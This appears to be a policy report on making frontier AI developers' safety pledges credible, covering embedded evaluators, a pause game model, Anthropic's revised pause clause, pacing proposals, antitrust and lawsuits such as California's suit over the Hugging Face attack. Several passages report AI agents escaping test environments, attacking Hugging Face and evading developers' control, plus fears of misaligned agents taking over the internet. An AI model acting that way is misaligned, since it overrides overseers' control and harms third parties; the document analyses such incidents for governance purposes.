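The employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September 2026 could remove much of the guesswork about how well they protect their model weights. An evaluator could check whether the people who can open the weights need that access for their jobs, ask to observe the insider threat programme, and hire specialists to attempt a theft. The public report would need only a pass or fail on each point, which would reveal little to a thief and would let a company that is careful but secretive receive an accurate score.

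Evaluators could also find out when tests happen. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. OpenAI was the only company to disclose this timing. An evaluator with access to internal records could establish the dates for every developer and check whether a worrying result had ever delayed a release.

An evaluator can have access and still not be independent. The institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer payment to outside testers. Some other companies disclose too little about whether their testers are free to publish. Before treating an evaluator's report as proof of compliance, a campaign should ask who paid for it, what the evaluator could not see, and whether the company could remove anything from it.

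Evaluators at different companies also need to ask the same questions, or their reports will be hard to compare. The 30 questions in the Wang study would be a reasonable start, with additions for dangers that the 2023 pledges missed, such as a model escaping during a test. Even then, an evaluator who finds that a company has broken its promise may be unable to do anything about it. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

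## Keeping pledges alive when companies compete

A developer that stops training on its own risks losing customers, researchers and its place at the frontier, and a rival may build the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping its pause clause in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else, so a company can evidently show some restraint alone. Campaigners need to know how much, and what would persuade companies to accept more.

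### A game with two companies

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about equally advanced, and each must decide whether to pause training until its safeguards are ready. The invented scores below combine profit with each company's wish to avoid a disaster, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

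If B pauses, A does better by pausing too, because 4 beats 3. If B races, A does better by racing, because 2 beats 0. B faces the same choice. Both would rather pause together than race together, but they can still end up racing because neither trusts the other to pause.

If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing earns A an average score of 4*q*, while racing earns it 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Pausing is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. So A will race if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will race, even though A would prefer that both pause.

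An unconditional pause clause commits A to the top row whatever B does. A conditional pledge removes the risk of pausing alone. Suppose each company can promise to pause only if the other makes the same promise. If both sign, each gets 4. If only one signs, neither has to pause, so both race and get 2. A company that signs gets 4 or 2, and one that refuses gets 2, so neither loses anything by signing.

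Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harsher game. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the score for racing against a paused rival rises from 3 to 5. Each company then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Signing the conditional pledge still leaves a company no worse off, but a signer can gain by secretly breaking it. If B has a chance *d* of catching A and going back to racing, which leaves both with 2, cheating earns A an average of 5 − 3*d*. That is less than the 4 A gets for keeping its word only if *d* is above one-third, so the pledge would need an inspector who catches cheats more than a third of the time.

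### Six signers

Suppose a pledge takes effect only if six developers all join, and each independently has an 80% chance of joining. The chance that all six join is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. For the pledge to have an 80% chance of taking effect, each developer would have to be about 96% likely to join.

Requiring fewer signers makes a pledge much more likely to take effect. A pledge that needs five of the six companies has a 66% chance of taking effect, and one that needs four has a 90% chance. But then a company can stay out and race while the others pause. The signers might tolerate this from a developer that is a year behind, but not from the leader. A campaign could instead name the two or three companies that must join and let the rest follow.

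Real companies also watch each other, so their choices aren't independent. A company may sign because another did, or the whole group may back out after one refusal. If all six always made the same choice, the chance would be 80%, which is a good reason to bring them together to discuss the pledge.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) modelled a more elaborate race in which developers copy the strategies that do well. Developers could agree to act safely, and those who broke the agreement faced a penalty from their peers or a government. These commitments worked well for society in all the short races modelled, whereas penalising every risky project could hold back useful work. The result depends on the penalty, which most AI pledges lack.

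### How Anthropic dropped its pause clause

Anthropic called its original policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version widened this exception, which appeared in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also have to press the US government to act.

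Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned some of the company's promises into recommendations for the whole industry, including a promise to protect model weights well enough to stop a hostile state from stealing them. Anthropic also added public safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. Under these rules, Anthropic could report that the industry's overall risk is too high and still release its model.

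What is left of the pause clause is in an appendix about competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
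| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Only the first two situations can lead to a pause, and both are rare. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields that affect international security. Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead with such a model, because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. The second situation requires good evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless company would release Anthropic from its promise. The appendix does not cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and only some are careful.

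Anthropic's pledge also differs from the conditional pledge in the game, which takes effect when the other company signs. Anthropic's takes effect when Anthropic decides that its rivals are safe enough, and Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell. A rival therefore can't be sure that improving its own safety would oblige Anthropic to wait.

### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

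Besides citing the danger of falling behind, Anthropic argued that one company might be unable to build some of the stronger safeguards alone. It pointed to a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said that defining its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

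Critics say Anthropic broke a promise, and whether they are right depends on what it had led people to believe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes the old commitment to pause as implied, while some critics say it was firmer. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the clause was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. The critics are right about that, even though anyone who had read the footnote could see that the clause allowed an exception. Anthropic also changed the promise before competition had forced it to choose whether to keep it. Its policy says that the situation it feared, in which it pauses while rivals continue with weak safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

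Williams and Freund work at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, but their assessment is their own. They preferred an honest, weaker policy partly because Anthropic, if it had kept the clause and used the exception, would have been tempted to argue that its own model added little to the danger, even when that wasn't true.

They also described what was lost with the change. A leading company that stopped work would have sent a credible warning and might have prompted others to act, which a worrying paragraph in a risk report won't do. If Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, they argued, it should be pushing harder for regulation. They suggested promises it could still make alone, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring board approval before it releases a sufficiently capable model. Campaigners could ask for either of these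 without first persuading OpenAI to do the same.

### Other companies' pause clauses

Williams and Freund worried that other developers would treat Anthropic's change as permission to weaken their own promises. That summer, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios reported that the panel called this "moving the goalposts".

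Anthropic's example can't fully explain why companies make exceptions for competition. OpenAI said in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Companies that face the same competition will tend to write the same exception, whether or not they copy each other.

A campaign should therefore expect this exception and bargain over its terms. It can ask who decides that a rival has pulled ahead, what evidence they need, and how much notice the public gets before the company resumes work.

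### The return of restraint in autumn 2026

The Hugging Face attack in July made executives more willing to slow down. Axios reported that, according to Altman, the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. That month more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the companies' temporary slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

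In September, days after one of his researchers had resigned in protest, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

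Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have helped little because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

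The first step, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to take, requires few enough resources that they can keep doing it while they compete, and it also lets each company learn what the other is doing. Anthropic moved quickly, and by 15 October it had started giving this access to a team from METR, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The update says Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and had begun talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

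OpenAI then cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation probably didn't weaken its position much. The cancellation is still better evidence of restraint than a framework, because OpenAI gave up a planned release.

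On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay had already begun when he announced it, so it wasn't a pledge that a campaign could have held him to beforehand.

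### Making restraint pay

The game assumes fixed scores, but a company can gain from being careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

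This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but suspects some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He objects more to the strategy behind it, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to attract staff and influence rivals, which pushes those rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful.

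The record since 2023 suggests that this kind of competition spreads practices better when they demand little of companies. Rivals copied Anthropic's safety framework within months, but no company's example preserved the pause clauses. A campaign could make more use of the hiring effect by asking researchers to tell recruiters which promises they care about.

### How much time the promises buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from the mathematical model that his organisation, the AI Futures Project, uses to forecast AI progress, and he thinks it slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but kept doing research. The estimate leaves out the 100 staff who changed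 jobs.

On the same day, Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Such a wait should slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, although researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

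In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost laughable. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop. Amodei rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Others want to cap capability itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that scored below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses improvements made after the first stage of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think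 that such a limit would help but that companies could game it. They point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers use no more than 15% of their computing power for research on more capable models. Developers would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an auditor would check the figures. The rest could go to serving customers and to safety research, so a company could keep earning money while it slowed down. However, it might be tempted to relabel some of its research to get around the cap.

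| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland); 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) |
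| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until AI progress accelerates explosively (Larsen and Dean) |

The second set of figures comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation. The measures also delay different milestones, and nobody can forecast any of these to the day. But the ranking is believable. The steps Anthropic has taken alone gain days or weeks, and only the compute cap comes close to the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably be too short, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

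### Proving that a company has slowed down

In the game, A pauses only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will too. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a pause would require participation by the leading developers and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Testing finished models can't show that a company has slowed, because it could be training a much stronger model in the meantime. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that such tests couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the point about timing is correct.

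METR's first months inside Anthropic show both the value and the limits of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which a speed limit would have to measure. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

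That is reasonable to hide, but a rival would want to see something close to it before agreeing to wait. One solution is for the same evaluator, or several using one method, to work inside every signing company and tell the others only whether that company is keeping to the limit. Developers would have to trust the evaluator a great deal and agree on what the limit measures, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice.

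Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, while METR has no such power behind it. His objection holds in the prisoner's dilemma, but it matters less in the first version of the game, where a company that believes its rival has paused wants to pause too, so honest information may be enough. Nobody knows which version is closer to reality, so a careful campaign would also ask for a penalty, such as a large sum that a company forfeits if the evaluator catches it cheating.

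### Competition law

A joint slowdown could also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a shared limit on how capable models may become looks rather like rivals agreeing to limit what they sell. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

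A company may generally decide on its own to wait, as Anthropic did. The conditional pledge is more awkward because "we will pause if you will" is close to inviting a deal. Sharing test methods or incident reports is probably less legally risky for companies than agreeing on release dates or limits on training. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. ABC News reported that Altman publicly said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of OpenAI's own safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether the company could agree with Anthropic to limit how fast they develop AI.

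Opinions differ on whether antitrust law should change. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked several contributors, who could argue that existing law already allows genuine, narrowly designed safety cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could let a few companies keep out newcomers or raise prices together. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and a joint speed limit could help it stay ahead.

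A campaign can reduce the legal risk without asking for a broad exemption. It can ask the government to convene the talks and propose the limit. It can also insist that prices, customers and business plans stay out of the talks, and that evaluators don't pass one company's secrets to another. The companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. Getting the letter takes time, and it doesn't stop private lawsuits, but it would take away an easy excuse for doing nothing.

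### Chinese developers

Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, American companies that paused for two years might find Chinese companies well ahead when they resumed. Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and concludes that it probably can't happen without China.

A shorter American slowdown might give Chinese companies less of an advantage than it seems to. Lifland and colleagues argue that it would slow those companies too, because they train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods and weights. This effect would fade as they relied more on their own research.

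Chinese observers have their own reasons for caution. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, an arrangement to slow AI would indeed need both countries, but Anthropic's proposals are part of a long effort to build a safety story that strengthens the company's market position. Anthropic also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, so Chinese officials may well see an American call for restraint as an attempt to keep China behind.

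Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far less ambitious than any of the three.

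American companies can make a joint pledge before resolving the problem of Chinese competition if they tie the pledge's terms to their lead over Chinese models. They could agree to keep a limit until an outside evaluator finds that a Chinese model is within, say, three months of their best. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the evaluator could test those models without anyone's permission. But it couldn't assess models that Chinese companies kept to themselves, so the signers would have to decide in advance how much risk from those models they could accept.

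## Giving a pledge legal force

A company that breaks a public pledge has usually not broken a contract, because nobody gave it anything in return for the promise. To make the pledge enforceable, a campaign has to attach it to another legal duty. The table shows four ways to do this. The first two use California law because most leading American developers are based there.

| | Who can sue | What they must prove | What the company can lose |
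|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | State and some local prosecutors; anyone who lost money or property | A public claim was likely to mislead people | Court orders and repayment; prosecutors can also seek up to $2,500 per violation |
| A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks | The state attorney general only | The company did not follow its framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
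| An agreement with an official | The official | The company broke a term | Usually a court order to comply |
| A contract with advocates or unions | Whoever signed it | The company broke a term | Whatever the contract allows an arbitrator or court to order |

Advocates can sue only if they have lost something or signed a contract. Otherwise they have to persuade an official to act, so much of their work is gathering evidence.

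### False assurances about safety

California's unfair competition law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A claim counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company can therefore break the law by falsely claiming to keep a safety pledge, even if the pledge was voluntary. Vague boasts like "we care deeply about safety" usually don't break the law, because courts treat them as opinion, but a court can check a specific claim, such as that staff monitor every test.

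Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI under this law on 16 November 2026, four months after its models attacked Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

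Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. A company can generally ignore an internal policy without breaking the law, but the breach becomes useful evidence if the company told the public the safeguards were in place.

His other main claim, which doesn't depend on a promise, is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably endangers the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

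The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation, but counted each of a very large number of brochures, sales conversations and other communications as a separate violation. Nobody knows yet how a court would count OpenAI's statements about its testing.

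The suit could also reveal a lot, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over more than it has given Bonta so far. His office had already served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

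The case has barely begun. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes Bonta explaining it in his newsletter on 22 November, and reports up to that date mention no ruling. OpenAI may still show that its statements were accurate when it made them, or that they covered its released models but not its experiments.

Other officials are using similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state asked for a temporary order to stop the company building new models without independent guardrails. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused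 training its most capable models. The lawsuit may have had little to do with this, since Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the pause. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, as it did after Facebook told users they could keep information private and then shared it. Facebook settled the charges in 2012 without paying a fine, but it accepted an order on how it handled privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of OpenAI, the commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

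### The suit to freeze AI development

On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The nonprofits want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on that date (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). They also want to bar AI systems from independently running research on more capable AI.

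The nonprofits rely on the same unfair competition law as Bonta, but mostly on its bans on unlawful and unfair practices, so they don't need to show that the companies lied about safety. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* treats the executives' warnings as broadly true. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and argues that companies that believe such things have no right to continue.

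Private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. This argument could succeed, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. The court ruled, however, that the cost of the lawsuit itself doesn't count. Even if the nonprofits win, they can't collect penalties or damages under this law, and they have asked only for a court order.

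Hetzscholdt thinks their evidence that companies are losing control of AI systems is much better than their case for a freeze. That seems right, because to enforce a freeze, a judge would have to decide when one model is more capable than another, for five companies at once, with no agreed measure of capability. A judge could more easily order a company to let outsiders check its test environment before it ran another hacking test.

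No defendant had responded and no court had ruled by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Citing CBS News, the article also mentions a separate suit accusing three of the companies sued for refusing to stop (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), along with SpaceX's AI business, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

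### A legal duty to follow a safety framework

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled or harmed, only that the company didn't follow its own framework. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

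The Midas Project tested this duty in September 2026. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier would require certain safeguards.

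OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of these models' system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project counts this as at least three violations. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that companies could choose their own rules but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

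OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra its highest rating for cyber risk. It says the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements.

That is a reasonable answer for cyber risk, where the missing tier may be little more than a paperwork omission. It doesn't work for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI might still argue that it assigned the tiers privately. The attorney general could ask to see them, but the Midas Project can't, and it can't sue under SB 53.

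The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and depends on how serious the violation is. OpenAI would owe at most $3 million for three releases, or $12 million if a court counted each of the four missing tiers separately. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $12 million within three hours. It is more likely to worry about a court ruling that it broke a safety law, especially if it is about to go public.

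SB 53 has other gaps. A company can change its framework and has 30 days to publish a major change and the reasons for it, so the public may learn of a new rule after it has taken effect. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also did not cover the Hugging Face attack. As signed in 2025, it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. Bonta cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws on the front page of his complaint against OpenAI, but not SB 53.

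### OpenAI's deal with California

An official with power over a company can demand promises in return for not using that power. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it wanted to reorganise its business to raise more money, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object.

After a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California Attorney General Rob Bonta in October 2025. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists concessions on using charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritizing safety and staying in California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new for-profit company. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The foundation also had a year to appoint one more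 director who did not sit on the for-profit company's board.

It met that deadline about six weeks early by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. A year after the deal, the *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of OpenAI, concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well, so they must both protect the charity's mission and look after the company's investors.

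The critics are harsher about safety, but their evidence is less clear. They point out that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams, though it did so over roughly two years, starting before the deal. They also doubt that the safety committee has enough staff, because its members are part-time directors. Outsiders can count directors but, by the critics' own account, can only question whether the committee has the adequate resources that the memorandum requires.

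The agreement did not stop OpenAI from running the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Thirteen months after Bonta announced that safety would be a priority, he was in court accusing the company of putting growth first. He could do so because the agreement didn't prevent him from suing under other laws.

Advocates can't enforce an agreement like this one, but they can influence what goes into it. The best time to do this is when the company needs something from the official, such as permission to reorganise or the end of a lawsuit. If OpenAI settles with California, Florida or the other states, a judge can make the settlement a court order, and breaking it could put the company in contempt of court. A campaign that wants six-monthly audits should send the attorneys general a finished clause before settlement talks begin.

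### The Bangladesh factory accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories in the building, but they checked working conditions, not whether the structure was sound. Within weeks, clothing brands including H&M and the owner of Zara signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 companies eventually joined. Labour rights groups that had campaigned for the agreement signed as witnesses.

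The brands had to pay for independent engineers to inspect their suppliers' factories and publish the results. If a factory needed repairs, the brands had to make sure it could afford them. If its owner refused to make the repairs, they had to stop buying from it.

A union that thought a brand was breaking the agreement could complain to a committee chaired by the International Labour Organization, with equal numbers of union and company members. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the decision. The unions could therefore hold a brand to the agreement without action by the Bangladeshi government and without proving that anyone had been hurt.

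They used this power against two brands in 2016, alleging that the brands had not made their suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both cases went to arbitrators in The Hague and ended in settlements. In January 2018, one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. The public could see that the system worked, but the terms kept both brands' names secret.

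The engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories, which employed about 2 million people. By the accord's own count, factories fixed more than 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many finished years late.

This doesn't prove that arbitration made the difference. Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable right to take a brand to arbitration. It reported that its factories had fixed 93% of their hazards by the end of 2018. Both schemes inspected factories and cut off those that refused to make repairs, much as the Amazon soy traders did with farms, and this probably explains most of the repairs. Arbitration did give the unions a way to act against a brand that neglected its obligations, a protection the Alliance's workers lacked.

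The accord's inspections also left out boilers until after July 2017, when one exploded at a factory under the accord and killed 13 people. An AI agreement written around the Hugging Face attack could likewise miss the next kind of accident, so it should let inspectors widen their checks without renegotiating the whole contract.

### A contract with an AI developer

No frontier developer is known to have signed a contract with campaigners like the accord. A developer would find such a contract harder to accept than the brands did, because the brands were promising to make their suppliers safer, while the developer would be opening its own research to inspection. It might still sign one to end a damaging campaign, or to reassure large customers who no longer trust its public pledges.

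Suppose OpenAI agreed to the audit clause drafted earlier, which requires tests every six months and published findings. To turn the clause into a contract, the parties would have to name a group that can bring complaints, an arbitrator to decide them, and a remedy.

Damages are a weak remedy for a broken pledge, because a court normally awards what the other party lost, and an advocacy group loses almost nothing when a developer skips an audit. The contract could fix a sum in advance, but American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm. It would be safer for the contract to let an arbitrator order the developer to hold the audit, paid for with money the developer deposited when it signed.

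The group would also need enough money to bring a case and no reason to avoid one. A group that receives donations from the developer, or depends on it for access to models, would be a poor choice. Unions have more experience enforcing commitments. The Writers Guild of America won limits on studios' use of AI in its 2023 contract and can take disputes to arbitration. But those terms protect its own members' work, and few researchers who build frontier models belong to a union that could bargain over how a company tests its models.

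The contract should require the arbitrator to publish the decision and name the company. Otherwise, a developer could break its promise, settle quietly and keep its reputation.

### Whether legal risk makes promises weaker

The main objection to giving pledges legal force is that companies will promise less. If a developer can be sued for breaking an exact promise but not a vague one, its lawyers will recommend the vague one. SB 53 makes this easy because it lets companies design their own practices. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California still has to settle how detailed companies' frameworks should be, among other questions.

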